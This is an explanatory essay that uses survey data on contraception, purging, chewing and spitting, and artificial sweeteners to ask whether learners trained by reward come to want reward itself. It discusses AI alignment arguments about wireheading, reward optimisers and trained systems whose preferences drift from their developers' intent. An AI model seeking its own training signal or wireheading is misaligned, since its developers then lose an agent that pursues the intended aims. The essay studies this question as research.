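# How often people separate pleasure from its biological purpose, and what this says about learning agents and reward

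## Reward, pleasure and fitness, and the three ways to separate them

Eating, sex and many other acts that helped human ancestors survive and have children are pleasant. People can now often get the pleasure without the benefit by using contraception, drinking sugar-free soda, taking drugs or, much more rarely, making themselves vomit after a meal. Evolutionary psychologists have long written about such practices because it seems at first that natural selection should have weeded them out. The practices also interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because many AI systems learn from a numerical reward, somewhat as animals learn from food. People are the most familiar example of a creature that learns this way and ends up wanting things.

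Purging came up in that debate when people discussed a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher. Turner argued against the common assumption that a machine trained by reward will come to want reward above all. Delicious food came up as a human counterexample. Turner thought it was some evidence, but weak, since most people do not build their lives around delicious food. A commenter agreed, noting that fullness limits how much anyone can enjoy eating, and that a person who wanted the pleasure for its own sake could get round the limit by vomiting and starting again. Yet there did not seem to the commenter to be many people with bulimia (an eating disorder of bingeing and purging) who purge mainly so they can eat more. The same commenter still suspected that most human motives, including the wish for status, trace back to rewards that evolution built in.

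Purging might be rare because people want meals and company more than they want sensations, or only because vomiting is unpleasant and harmful. Choosing between these explanations requires some definitions first, and then numbers.

### Reward, wanting and liking

Reward is the signal, in a brain or in a training process, that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. Pleasure is the felt enjoyment that often accompanies reward. Fitness is success in passing on genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness, and an aunt who feeds her nieces adds to hers. Fitness is measured over generations, and the brain can't sense it, only sweetness, warmth, touch and other things that used to go along with it.

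Reinforcement learning is learning in which reward strengthens whatever produced it. In the computer version, an agent finds itself in some situation, takes an action, receives a number as its reward and lands in a new situation. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow in the long run if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

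new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)]

Here r is the reward just received, α sets how quickly the agent revises its estimates, and γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. Actions that lead to reward, or to situations close to reward, become more frequent.

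That formula does not include fitness, and a good reward need not resemble fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed this with a simulated creature on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature gained a point of fitness for every time step in which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness directly, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the combinations of hunger and thirst, and let the creature learn under each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised thirst, giving a hungry creature −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, however, the creature avoided thirst but gained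 little fitness. So a creature can do best with a reward for something that has no fitness value of its own. If the world then changed so that thirst no longer interfered with eating, the creature would still be rewarded for drinking, but drinking would no longer improve its fitness.

Singh and colleagues also stress that an animal's reward signal always arises inside its body. In this sense, the reward is the brain's response to pizza rather than the pizza itself, and other things can set off the same response.

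Neuroscientists draw finer distinctions, and often use "reward" for all the components together. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) separates it into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the pleasure a thing gives when it arrives. Wanting, in this technical sense, is a pull toward a thing or signs of it, and it can act without any conscious plan or expectation of enjoyment. Learning covers the associations that let an animal predict what comes next.

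Liking, wanting and learning usually go together, but experiments can separate them. Researchers measure liking in animals by facial reactions. Both human babies and rats lick their lips or stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In rats, injecting an opioid into a particular spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region, doubles or triples the liking reactions to sugar. Berridge and colleagues report that almost anywhere else in that region, the injection makes rats eat more without any sign that they enjoy it more. Rats can also like food without seeking it when they lack dopamine, a chemical messenger. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas. They never ate or drank on their own, yet they showed normal liking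 reactions to a sweet solution placed in the mouth. Learning can be separated from wanting as well. When a lever slides out of the wall just before food arrives, some rats rush to the lever and gnaw it while others go to the food tray, though the lever predicts the food equally well for all of them.

In the clearest human case, experienced cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either, and told the researcher that both were placebo and that they were sampling them equally, but they chose the cocaine more often. On the definitions above, this is reward without pleasure, so the fact that people keep doing something doesn't by itself show that they do it for pleasure.

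### Three kinds of loophole

In the normal chain, an act triggers a reward, the reward makes the act more frequent, and doing the act more often gave human ancestors, on average, more surviving descendants. A loophole is a practice that keeps the reward but removes the consequence for fitness. The three ways to do this are blocking, substitution and direct stimulation.

Blocking leaves the act unchanged but prevents what would have followed. Contraception is the obvious example, and purging is another, since the person tastes and swallows a real meal before getting rid of it. In a passage from *The Moral Animal* quoted by Econlib (2010), Robert Wright explains why people can want sex without wanting children. People evolved to love sex, and then to love the children who resulted. They didn't need to evolve to look forward to having children, because sex led to children anyway until effective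 contraception arrived.

With substitution, the person swaps the original stimulus for another that sets off much the same response. Sucralose, for example, tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Pornography is another substitute. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains in *Against Nature* that before photography, a sexual image could only come from light reflecting off an actual body, so a brain that responded to the image did well enough.

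Direct stimulation uses a drug or an electrode to act on the reward mechanism itself, without the behaviour that would normally trigger it. Alignment researchers call this wireheading. Reviews of addiction commonly describe drugs as "hijacking" a system that evolved for food and sex, and *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’* collects several examples of the metaphor. Drugs fit this category less neatly than the metaphor suggests, because nicotine, morphine and cocaine are plant poisons that, according to *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, evolved to deter animals from eating the plant. Researchers don't yet know why brains find these deterrents rewarding, and a resemblance to the signal for food is only one possible explanation.

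The three ways differ in how clearly they show people's motives. A couple who use a condom still have each other, so they could be seeking closeness as easily as pleasure. Someone who watches pornography alone does without a partner, but the images may interest them for reasons beyond the feeling they produce. If people freely chose an electrode that delivered only pleasure over the rest of life, that would be the best evidence that they pursue pleasure itself, because the electrode would offer nothing else. Among common practices, drug use comes closest to this, but drugs also relieve pain, keep people awake and make socializing easier.

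### Two questions that contraception seems to answer at once

One question is whether people pursue fitness, the outcome that selection favoured. Another is whether they pursue reward itself or the things that have brought them reward, such as food, lovers and friends. Writers on evolution and on AI often treat an answer to the first question as if it also answered the second.

There is strong evidence that people don't maximize their genetic fitness. Pinker lists contraception, adoption, vows of celibacy, pornography and heroin, and concludes that the picture of the brain as a fitness maximizer is plainly wrong. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res (2022), imagines someone offering to remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and install cold reasoning that would serve your genes better. Soares would refuse,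 and expects that you would too. One commenter, Shoshannah Tekofsky, objected that some people do plan their lives around the number and quality of their children, though she thought they were a small minority at present. She also argued that birth control is too recent for selection to have caught up with it.

If every fertile couple in a country used contraception, that would show that they were not trying to maximise their descendants, but not what they wanted instead. Some couples might want the physical pleasure and care little who supplied it, while others might want each other and find the idea of the same pleasure from a machine repellent. The statistics would not distinguish between them.

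Pinker's essay overlooks the reward question in this way. Midway through, he writes that human goals are about "health and lovers and children and friends", but in the last paragraph people have "the goal of pursuing satisfying thoughts and feelings". His argument against fitness maximising works equally well with either description, which is presumably why he felt no need to choose. But the goals are different, and someone who wants friends will behave like someone who wants the feeling of having friends only until they can get the feeling without the friends.

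The two questions also concern different processes. Quintin Pope, another commenter on So8res's post, pointed out that evolution could shape the brain's reward circuitry and how it learns, while values form within a single lifetime. Early humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so no amount of reward could have taught them to value it. But every child experiences pleasure, so people's failure to pursue fitness is poor evidence that they will also fail to pursue pleasure.

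The same distinction applies to arguments about AI. In their 2025 book, summarized in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose to illustrate the worry that a trained system's preferences will end up as far from what its developers wanted as sucralose is from sugar. This is the fitness question, with developers in the place of natural selection. Whether the system would seek its own training signal is the reward question, and the sucralose example provides little evidence about that.

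### Pizza without pleasure, or pleasure without pizza

Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the essay's example, the task is eating pizza, and such an agent would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

In a footnote, Turner imagined offering a similar choice to someone about to eat, with pleasure in place of reward. Turner guessed that most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza, unless they were really hungry and needed the calories, and reasoned that they would choose the pizza without the pleasure if they simply steered toward futures in which they had eaten pizza. This is a notable concession from someone arguing that reward will not usually become a learner's main goal, though the guess rests on intuition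 rather than survey data.

How much Turner's footnote concedes depends on whether pleasure is the same as reward and on how strongly people want it. The footnote is about pleasure, which Turner says is probably not the brain's learning signal. The cocaine users worked for a dose they could not feel, which suggests that this caution is right. On strength, Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, the wish for more reward when all else is equal, from a strong one, in which reward is the only thing the agent cares about. Byrnes thinks that nearly all humans have at most the weak kind, even if one equates reward with pleasure. A weak drive is enough to make people choose the pleasure in the pizza test, because little else is at stake in a slice of pizza. It is much less obvious that most people would choose the feeling over a friendship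 or a child.

Martin Randall, commenting on So8res's post, argued that asking an intelligent being what it would do in hypothetical cases cannot reveal what it is really optimising for, because people tend to give, and even to think, the socially acceptable answer. This is a reason to look at what people do when they actually have a loophole available.

### What a base rate needs before it means anything

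A base rate is the share of a stated population that does something in a stated period, and changing either the population or the period can change the rate. Between 25 and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, according to Robinson and Berridge, while under 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain go on to problematic use. Neither figure gives the share of adults who use heroin. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, so a lifetime rate will be much higher than a rate for the past month.

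The next factors are access and drawbacks, which include expense, pain, illness, shame and lost years. Few people in 1800 watched pornography, but we can't infer their wishes from this because they had little access to it. One participant in the online debate suggested that many people may abstain from drugs because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a whole life. If so, a low rate of drug use is what we should expect from prudent reward-seekers. Drawbacks also resolve an apparent conflict in Turner's discussion. Most people might choose pleasure without drawbacks over pizza, while hardly any might purge, because purging has serious drawbacks.

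People take drugs for pleasure, but also to fit in or to ease anxiety. Robinson and Berridge think such reasons may fully explain the drug use of many people who never become addicted. Survey counts of drug users don't separate these motives, and even users who are asked why they take a drug can't report a motive they don't feel.

Finally, a practice can either replace the natural act or be added to it. A person who drinks diet soda and then eats a normal dinner has added a sweet taste without giving up any food. Turner's test is stricter, because people pass it only if they take the reward in place of the task. The commenter's remark about bulimia was at least careful about motive, since it concerned people who purge in order to eat more. A count of everyone who purges would include many who do it from fear of gaining weight, and the pleasure of food may have little to do with their purging.

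## Purging, and chewing food without swallowing it

In research on eating disorders, purging means self-induced vomiting or the misuse of laxatives or diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water). It is a symptom of more than one illness. People with bulimia nervosa binge (eat an unusually large amount while feeling unable to stop) and then compensate at least weekly by purging, fasting or exercising to excess. Their opinion of themselves also depends heavily on their weight or shape. People with binge-eating disorder binge about as often but do not regularly compensate, and people with purging disorder purge without bingeing.

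If people purged to enjoy more food, most people who purge should also eat a great deal, and people who eat a great deal should find purging attractive. Surveys allow an imperfect check of both predictions.

### How many people purge

Published rates run from under 1% to nearly 10%, mainly because researchers counted different things. *Prevalence of purging at age 16 and associations with negative outcomes* (Solmi, Sonneville and colleagues, 2014) analysed questionnaires from girls in England, the United States and northern Finland. *Adolescent risk factors for purging in young women* (Stephen, Rose and colleagues, 2014) followed girls in a national American sample into early adulthood. *Epidemiology of eating disorders, eating disordered behaviour, and body image disturbance* (Mitchison and Mond, 2015) collected figures for both sexes, including some from a German survey of 2,520 people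 aged 14 and over. *Eating Disorder Behaviors Are Increasing* (Hay, Mond and colleagues, 2008) reported results from household interviews in South Australia.

| People | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English girls, about 16 | Any purging in the past year | 9.8% | Solmi and colleagues |
| American girls, about 16 | Any purging in the past year | 7.3% | Solmi and colleagues |
| Finnish girls, about 15 | Any purging in the past year | 3.5% | Solmi and colleagues |
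| Australians aged 20–44 | Any purging in the past month | Women 4.0%, men 1.5% | Mitchison and Mond |
| Germans aged 14 and over | Any laxative misuse in the past month | Women 2.4%, men 0.8% | Mitchison and Mond |
| Germans aged 14 and over | Any vomiting in the past month | Women 1.3%, men 0.4% | Mitchison and Mond |
| American girls and young women, three waves | Any purging in the past seven days | 0.40%, 0.88%, 0.56% | Stephen and colleagues |
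| South Australians aged 15 and over | Purging at least weekly for three months | 0.7% in 1995, 1.5% in 2005 | Hay and colleagues |

Much of the spread comes from the length of the period covered. American girls appear twice in the table, at 7.3% for the past year and under 1% for the past week. The past-week question was also limited to girls who had first said they were trying to lose weight or keep it steady. Counting only repeated vomiting lowers the rate too. Of the German women, 1.3% had vomited at least once in the past month but only 0.3% had done so four times or more, so most of those who had purged this way were not doing it weekly.

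The gap between the English and Finnish girls is harder to interpret. The Finns were about a year and a half younger on average, and purging becomes more common in the middle teens. Only 36% of the English girls who received a questionnaire gave complete answers, compared with 57% of the Finns. Solmi and colleagues suggest that culture may explain some of the remaining difference, but they could not test this.

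The doubling of weekly purging in South Australia looks less like a lasting rise when compared with other years of the state's annual household survey. Hay and colleagues counted 24 people who purged weekly in 1995 and 54 in 2005. *The changing demographic profile of eating disorder behaviors in the community* (Mitchison, Hay and colleagues, 2014) reports 28 in 1998 and 30 in 2008, and figures in Aouad's doctoral thesis, *Chew and Spit (CHSP)* (2019), add up to 27 in 2016. Every sample held about 3,000 people, so about 1% of adults purged weekly in most of these years, and 2005 appears unusual. The people who reported purging in 2005 were also surprisingly old, with a mean age of 48, and a fifth of them were 65 or over. Some may have been taking laxatives or diuretics partly for medical reasons.

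### Diagnoses, and why student surveys run higher

More people purge at some point than meet the full criteria for bulimia. *An update on the prevalence of eating disorders in the general population* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pooled general-population studies and estimated that, at some point in their lives, 0.63% of people have bulimia (1.22% of women and 0.38% of men) and 1.53% have binge-eating disorder. Bulimia may be getting rarer. *Incidence, prevalence and mortality of anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa* (van Eeden, van Hoeken and Hoek, 2021) cites Dutch family doctors' records in which new cases fell from 8.6 per 100,000 people a year in the late 1980s to 3.2 in the late 2000s.

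Young people have higher rates, but the estimates are imprecise. In *The global prevalence of eating disorders in children and young people*, Faria, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) estimated that 1.11% of people up to age 24 have bulimia at any one time, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 2.19%. For all eating disorders combined, estimates in the studies they pooled ranged from 0.25% in Iran to 22.2% in Australia. Region and the choice of diagnostic interview explained much of the difference.

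Surveys of students produce still larger numbers. In March 2026, Al-bawah, Baklola and colleagues reported in *Prevalence and risk factors of disordered eating risk among Yemeni medical students* that 30.4% of 3,540 students had screened positive. The screening questionnaire adds up attitudes and habits, and a high score means only that the person should be properly assessed, so the figure doesn't measure how many students purge or are ill. The students had also chosen to follow a link sent round by their colleges and on social media, which people with eating problems may be more inclined to do. The survey's other results suggest that something like this happened, since 31.6% of the students said that a health professional had already diagnosed them with an eating disorder, about 35 times the lifetime rate that Qian and colleagues found in the general population.

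The difference is partly due to age, since bulimia most often begins between 15 and 29, and partly due to research method. Van Eeden and colleagues report that between 0.5% and 8.7% of women appear to have bulimia at a given time when researchers use only questionnaires, compared with 0.6% when they screen people first and then interview them.

Household interviews probably underestimate how many people purge. Mitchison and Mond note that people with eating disorders are more likely than others to refuse to take part, partly out of shame and denial, and those who do take part may not want to tell an interviewer about vomiting. The true rate of weekly purging among adults is probably somewhat higher than the 1% or so that South Australians reported.

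### Whether people purge so that they can eat more

Most of the girls who purged in the three cohorts said they did not binge: 60% in England, 76% in the United States and 72% in Finland. The English figure must leave out a few girls with missing answers, because 89 of all 157 who purged would be 57%. A girl counted as a binge eater only if she binged at least monthly, so one who binged and purged three times in the year would have counted as not bingeing. In the English and American cohorts, she also had to feel out of control. A girl who ate a large amount without feeling out of control and then purged would therefore have counted as not bingeing, although we would expect to find girls like her if people purged for pleasure.

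That reading is unlikely because Solmi and colleagues counted only girls who answered yes to a question about purging to control weight.

The other surveys also tied purging to weight. Someone who vomited only to make room for dessert could truthfully have answered no in the Adelaide survey. In the American national study, they would have been asked about purging only if they were also watching their weight. Nobody has counted such people, so the low rates cannot show that they are rare, and the evidence that they are rare is indirect.

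Some purging is done by people who binge. In South Australia in 2005, Hay and colleagues found 205 people who binged weekly and 54 who purged weekly. Even if everyone who purged also binged, about three-quarters of the binge eaters did not purge weekly. The actual overlap was much smaller. Of the 24 people with bulimia, only six purged. The rest compensated by fasting or strict dieting, which would make little sense if their aim was to enjoy more food. Another 70 people had binge-eating disorder.

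Binge-eating disorder is not more common than bulimia everywhere. The pooled rates come from different sets of studies, and the figure for bulimia includes several Asian surveys that found almost none; in Western countries alone it rises to 1.02%. Among the surveys Qian and colleagues list, an American one of 36,309 adults found 318 people who had ever had binge-eating disorder and 92 who had ever had bulimia, but in a Swiss one of 10,038 people the numbers were 162 and 167. Still, a large share of the people who regularly eat far past fullness don't regularly purge, and put up with the discomfort and weight gain. If purging were mainly a way to eat more, these people ought to be the ones who do it most.

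A binge is a poor model of enjoyment, because feeling unable to stop is part of its definition. Bingeing may be closer to "wanting", in Berridge and colleagues' technical sense, than to "liking". People who binge and purge are therefore not much like a gourmet who purges to enjoy more food.

In the German survey, laxative misuse was about twice as common as vomiting among both women and men. Laxatives act long after a meal has left the stomach, so they can't make room for more food. People who take them to compensate for a meal must have another reason, and the one they report is fear of gaining weight.

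Earlier research reviewed by Solmi and colleagues found that women who purge without bingeing have a stronger drive for thinness and are less satisfied with their bodies than healthy women. In Solmi and colleagues' own data, girls who purged had 2.2 times the odds of depressive symptoms in England and 3.7 times in the United States, after the researchers adjusted for binge eating and family background. In *Eating Disorders*, a study of vomiting and oral hygiene, 17 patients were asked how their mouths felt after vomiting. They most often reported dryness and disgust, followed by throat pain and a bad taste.

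But one woman whom Aouad interviewed turned to chewing and spitting when she could no longer purge, because she still wanted to binge without absorbing the food. She had evidently felt free to eat because she could purge. Christopher Fairburn, the psychiatrist who developed the best-known talking therapy for bulimia, thought this was common. He argued that patients' belief in purging removes one of the main deterrents to a binge, even though purging is much less effective than they suppose. When the 17 patients said what they ate after losing control, they mentioned sweets and biscuits as often as ordinary meals, and both more often than anything else.

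Purging does lead some people to eat more, including some delicious food, because it removes their fear of gaining weight. The online commenter had instead imagined someone purging so they could keep eating after they were full. A person who loved food and didn't fear gaining weight could have the biscuits, stop when full and eat again at supper.

### Chewing and spitting

Some people chew food and spit it out. This is a purer test of the wish for taste than purging, because the person never swallows, so there is no vomiting and no full stomach to end the meal. Like purging, it is usually part of an eating disorder, and there is little good research on it. In their review *Chew and Spit (CHSP)*, Aouad, Hay and colleagues (2016) found only nine usable studies, all of patients. They rated seven as low in quality, and three were case reports covering four women in total. A later paper, *Chew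 and spit (CHSP) in bariatric patients* (Aouad, Stedal and colleagues, 2021), describes three women who had sought or undergone weight-loss surgery.

Chewing food without swallowing it is common among people with eating disorders. In the Korean study that Aouad and colleagues review, 24.5% of 359 patients with eating disorders did it, and they had stronger food cravings and worried more about their shape than the other patients. Among patients in an American hospital who did it, nine in ten had at some time felt unable to stop, and 70% had felt this even with modest amounts of food.

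In the general population, the share of people who report chewing and spitting out food depends on the question they are asked. In the 2016 South Australian survey, 13 of 3,047 people (0.4%) had done this in the past three months to control their weight or shape. Ten of the 13 placed great importance on weight or shape, and five had a diagnosable eating disorder. Aouad and co-workers surveyed 5,111 pupils aged 11 to 19 in New South Wales and found that 12.2% had done this in the past four weeks.

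Pupils reported how many times they had spat out food before swallowing it. The question did not mention weight, so a child who spat out gristle or a disliked vegetable could have been counted. Most of those counted had done it one to three times, and only 6% of this group also reported repeated vomiting. Among the 2.1% of pupils who had done it eight times or more, 48% reported repeated vomiting. The frequent group looks like the adult patients, but many in the occasional group may have been fussy eaters, so 12.2% is a poor estimate of how many teenagers want to taste food without eating it.

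People who chew and spit talk about pleasure far more openly than people who purge. Aouad interviewed 18 people who chew and spit, all but one of them women, and most said chewing and spitting let them enjoy foods they had forbidden themselves without the guilt of eating them. They also said it soothed them, shut out distressing thoughts or kept them from bingeing and purging. One felt as if in "a parallel universe" where only the food mattered. The pleasure did not last, and participants described shame and disgust afterwards. They worried about their teeth and their money, and some called the habit an addiction they wished they had never started. The participants were volunteers, and several hoped that taking part would help them, so they may have been more troubled by the habit than most people who do it.

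One of the case reports comes closer to the simple loophole. A woman with no history of an eating disorder began chewing and spitting while on a strict, doctor-supervised diet, and the clinicians suggested that she may have wanted to avoid feeling deprived. Aouad and colleagues think athletes and people with diabetes may do the same to taste food their diets rule out, but no one has counted how many do.

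This evidence shows that people value taste even when they don't swallow the food, but not that they prefer taste to food, as Turner's pizza test would require. People who haven't ruled out eating nearly always swallow. The people in these studies had already decided not to swallow or had become too frightened to, so their only alternative to tasting food was going without it.

### The Romans

The well-known story that Romans vomited at banquets to make room for more food usually rests on a line by the Stoic philosopher Seneca, who had good reason to exaggerate. He wrote to his mother Helvia from exile on Corsica that the rich vomit so that they can eat and eat so that they can vomit. He was assuring her that poverty is no great hardship, and the line is part of an attack on luxury in which he also complains about delicacies shipped from the far ends of the empire.

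The other supposed proof, the vomitorium, was a passage in a theatre or amphitheatre. Macrobius, writing in the fifth century, says the name came from the way crowds poured out of these passages into their seats. Popular accounts describe the vomitorium as a room where diners went to be sick, but no ancient author describes such a room.

In December 45 BC Cicero had Julius Caesar to dinner, and later told a friend that Caesar was on a course of emetics and so ate and drank without worry and with pleasure. Celsus, who wrote on medicine in the first century AD, thought vomiting was sometimes good for the health but condemned it as an aid to luxury. He warned that nobody who wanted to reach old age should make it a daily habit, which suggests that some people did. Suetonius says the emperor Vitellius managed three or four feasts a day by regularly vomiting, but he was collecting scandal about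 a dead and despised ruler.

Historians generally accept that some wealthy Romans vomited around dinner, often for their health, but reject the idea that it was a normal part of a banquet. Caesar's dinner shows that a person can plan to vomit and enjoy the meal more because of it. But a few anecdotes about the richest men in Rome aren't enough to estimate how common the practice was, even among the rich.

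### What another helping costs

Fullness limits the pleasure of eating in two ways. As the stomach stretches and food reaches the gut, nerves and hormones signal to the brain, and the urge to eat fades. The pleasure of each food also fades as a person eats it, faster than the pleasure of foods they haven't eaten, so someone who can't face more potatoes may still want pudding. When physiologists let food drain out of a rat's stomach as it eats, the rat keeps eating long past the point where it would normally stop, which shows how much the stomach and gut matter. Similarly, one of Aouad's interviewees said that chewing and spitting let her "'eat' for a very long time".

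Purging comes too late to work like this, because fullness has already spoiled the end of the meal, and vomiting is itself uncomfortable. Nausea may also make later meals less pleasant, because animals and people readily learn to dislike flavours that precede it. Bulimia damages teeth and can upset the balance of salts that keeps the heart beating regularly. Van Eeden and colleagues report that people with bulimia may be five or more times as likely to die over a given period as their peers. They add that shame often leads people to delay or avoid seeking help, although treatment exists.

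These drawbacks give even someone who cares only about the pleasure of food good reason not to purge. Appetite returns by itself in a few hours, so purging would only let them eat a second dinner a little sooner. The rarity of purging for pleasure is therefore weak evidence about what people ultimately want. Chewing and spitting is somewhat better evidence, because it avoids vomiting and a full stomach and is still uncommon among adults, though shame and wasted food may discourage it too. Not everyone sees fullness as an obstacle, either, since many people now pay for drugs that reduce their appetite. Diet drinks would be a better test of how much people want taste for its own sake, because they come much closer to being cheap, respectable and painless.

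## Artificial sweeteners and fat substitutes

Low-calorie sweeteners such as aspartame, sucralose and stevia taste sweet but supply little or no energy in the amounts people use. García-Cáceres and Tschöp say sucralose is 600 times as sweet as table sugar, so a can of soft drink needs only a few hundredths of a gram. The drinker gets much of the pleasure of sugar for about the same money and doesn't feel ill afterwards. If people care a lot about pleasant tastes and little about the energy that used to come with them, sweeteners should be very popular.

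Artificial sweeteners are popular, but they have replaced less sugar than this reasoning suggests, partly because the gut responds differently to sweeteners than to sugar.

### How many people use sweeteners

About half of British adults consume a product containing a low-calorie sweetener in any four-day period. Seesen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Association of low-calorie sweetened product consumption and intakes of free sugar*, analysed food diaries from 8,304 adults and found that 46% did so in 2008–09 and 49% in 2018–19. Over the same years, the typical user's intake of these products rose from 132 to 170 grams a day, or about half a can of diet drink. The heaviest users accounted for the whole increase.

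*United States Dietary Trends Since 1800* reports that 3.3% of Americans said they used sweeteners in 1965 and 15.1% in 2004. *Low-/No-Calorie Sweeteners*, a review of intakes around the world, reports 41.4% of American adults and 25.1% of children for 2009–2012. Use grew in the 2000s, but it is unlikely to have more than doubled in a few years, so some of the jump probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted. As with purging, the figure also depends on the period a survey covers. *Diet-Quality and Socio-Demographic Factors Associated with Non-Nutritive Sweetener Use* reports that 18.2% of Australian adults and 8.5% of children had a sweetener on a single day.

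Many people consume sweeteners without choosing them. After Chile introduced warning labels for sugary food in 2016, manufacturers sold more products containing sweeteners, and *Intake of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners in Chilean Children* found that all 250 schoolchildren surveyed had consumed at least one sweetener in the previous month. Probably not all of them were looking for sugar substitutes. In the United States, the share of households buying products that combine sugar with a sweetener rose from 47% in 2002 to 74% in 2018. British manufacturers have also replaced some of the sugar in ordinary lemonade, squash and energy drinks, so people can start consuming sweeteners without changing what they buy.

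Urine tests detect sweeteners whether or not people know they have had them. Schröter, O'Brien and colleagues tested pooled Australian urine samples for four sweeteners in *Monitoring Population Exposure to Low‐ and No‐Calorie Sweeteners via Pooled Urine Analysis* (2026), but pooled samples can't show how many people were users. In a 2017 American trial, Allison Sylvetsky and colleagues individually tested 18 young adults who said they did not use sweeteners, and found sucralose in the urine of eight before the trial began.

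Diet drinks are a better guide to deliberate use, because they are usually labeled "diet" or "zero" on the front of the can. About 20% of Americans drank them in 2009–2010, according to the same review of worldwide intakes. That is well below the headline figures for sweeteners, but far above the roughly 1% of South Australian adults who purge weekly.

### What users say they want

People usually choose sweeteners to control their weight, avoid raising their blood sugar or protect their teeth. Mouth bacteria turn sugar into the acid that causes decay, but they can't do this with sweeteners. Indirect evidence suggests that weight and health are the main reasons. *Consumption of Low-Calorie Sweeteners among U.S. Adults* (Drewnowski and Rehm, 2014) found that users ate more vegetables and whole grains and exercised more than non-users. But the British users who consumed the most sweetener drank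 less water and ate less unprocessed food than non-users.

Taste was the most common reason people gave for drinking low-calorie sweetened drinks in a survey by Victoria Catenacci and colleagues (2014). The survey covered 434 members of an American register of people who had lost at least 30 pounds and kept the weight off for a year. Just over half had these drinks regularly. Of those, 54% mentioned taste, 40% thirst, 27% routine and only 22% cutting calories, though 78% thought the drinks helped them control their calorie intake.

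People's reasons for drinking diet cola depend on what they would otherwise have drunk, so these answers are less contradictory than they look. People choose it over water because it tastes better, and over ordinary cola because it has fewer calories. Both motives are needed to explain the purchase, but only taste involves pleasure.

### More sweetness, or the same sweetness for fewer calories

A person who wanted sweetness for its own sake, and had held back only because of the calories, might respond to sweeteners by having more sweet things in total. Two studies by PepsiCo researchers let us check this. *Estimated Sweetness in US Diet Among Children and Adults Declined* (Kamil, Wilson and Rehm, 2021) used American surveys, and *Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom* (Kutepova, Kamil and colleagues, 2025) used British ones. Both counted each diet product as if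 it contained the sugar in its sugary counterpart. PepsiCo sells both diet and sugary drinks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the method is simple and the trends are large.

| Grams per person per day | Sugar | Sweeteners, as equivalent sugar | Total sweetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2008–09 | 97.3 | 8.0 | 105.3 |
| United Kingdom, 2018–19 | 81.6 | 12.6 | 94.2 |
| United States, 2001–02 | 139 | 14 | 152 |
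| United States, 2017–18 | 108 | 9.2 | 117 |

Total sweetness fell in both countries. In Britain, the extra sweeteners offset less than a third of the drop in sugar. Americans cut down on both sugar and sweeteners. Sweeteners supplied 13% of British sweetness in the latest years and 10.5% of American sweetness over the whole period. The sugar column includes the sugar in fruit and milk, so sweeteners have a larger share of the sweetness that manufacturers and cooks add.

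Worldwide sales show a similar pattern for drinks. *Global trends in added sugars and non-nutritive sweetener use* (Russell, Baker and colleagues, 2023) found that the quantity of sweetener sold in drinks per person rose by 36% between 2007 and 2019, while the total sweetness of drinks fell by about 10%. Packaged food became about 8% sweeter, but the increase came from added sugar.

British adults with obesity got 17.9% of the sweetness in their diets from sweeteners, compared with 10.1% for those of healthy weight, although total sweetness was nearly the same in both groups. People seem to be trying to keep the sweetness they are used to while consuming fewer calories.

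Seesen and colleagues, however, found that sweetener users and non-users did not differ significantly in how much free sugar (added sugar plus the sugar in honey, syrup and juice) they consumed in 2008–09. If users have as much sugar as non-users, and sweeteners as well, their diets are sweeter overall. Among British children, the heaviest users got less of their energy from free sugar than non-users in 2008–09, but *Association of low-calorie sweetened product consumption and intakes of free sugar and ultra-processed foods in UK children* found that this difference had disappeared by 2018–19. These comparisons can't show what users would have eaten without sweeteners. People with a sweet tooth are probably more likely to buy diet drinks, and without them might have had more sugar than average.

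Trials avoid this problem by assigning sweeteners at random. In the Netherlands, Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) gave 641 children a daily drink containing either sugar or sweeteners for 18 months. The children who received sweeteners gained about a kilogram less. A later analysis by Martijn Katan and colleagues estimated that the thinner half of the children made up about 65% of the missing calories by eating more of other foods, while the heavier half made up only 13%. The drinks were disguised, so the thinner children's bodies seem to have detected the missing calories without the children knowing about them.

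Adults in trials also replace only some of the calories they save. A 2022 review for the World Health Organization found that people assigned to use more sweeteners consumed about 38 grams less sugar a day, or about 150 calories, and about 130 fewer calories in total. They also weighed about 0.7 kilograms less on average. Observational studies often find that sweetener users gain more weight, as Russell and colleagues note, but people who are gaining weight have a reason to switch to diet drinks. The WHO nevertheless advised against using sweeteners for weight control in 2023, partly because their long-term effects are uncertain.

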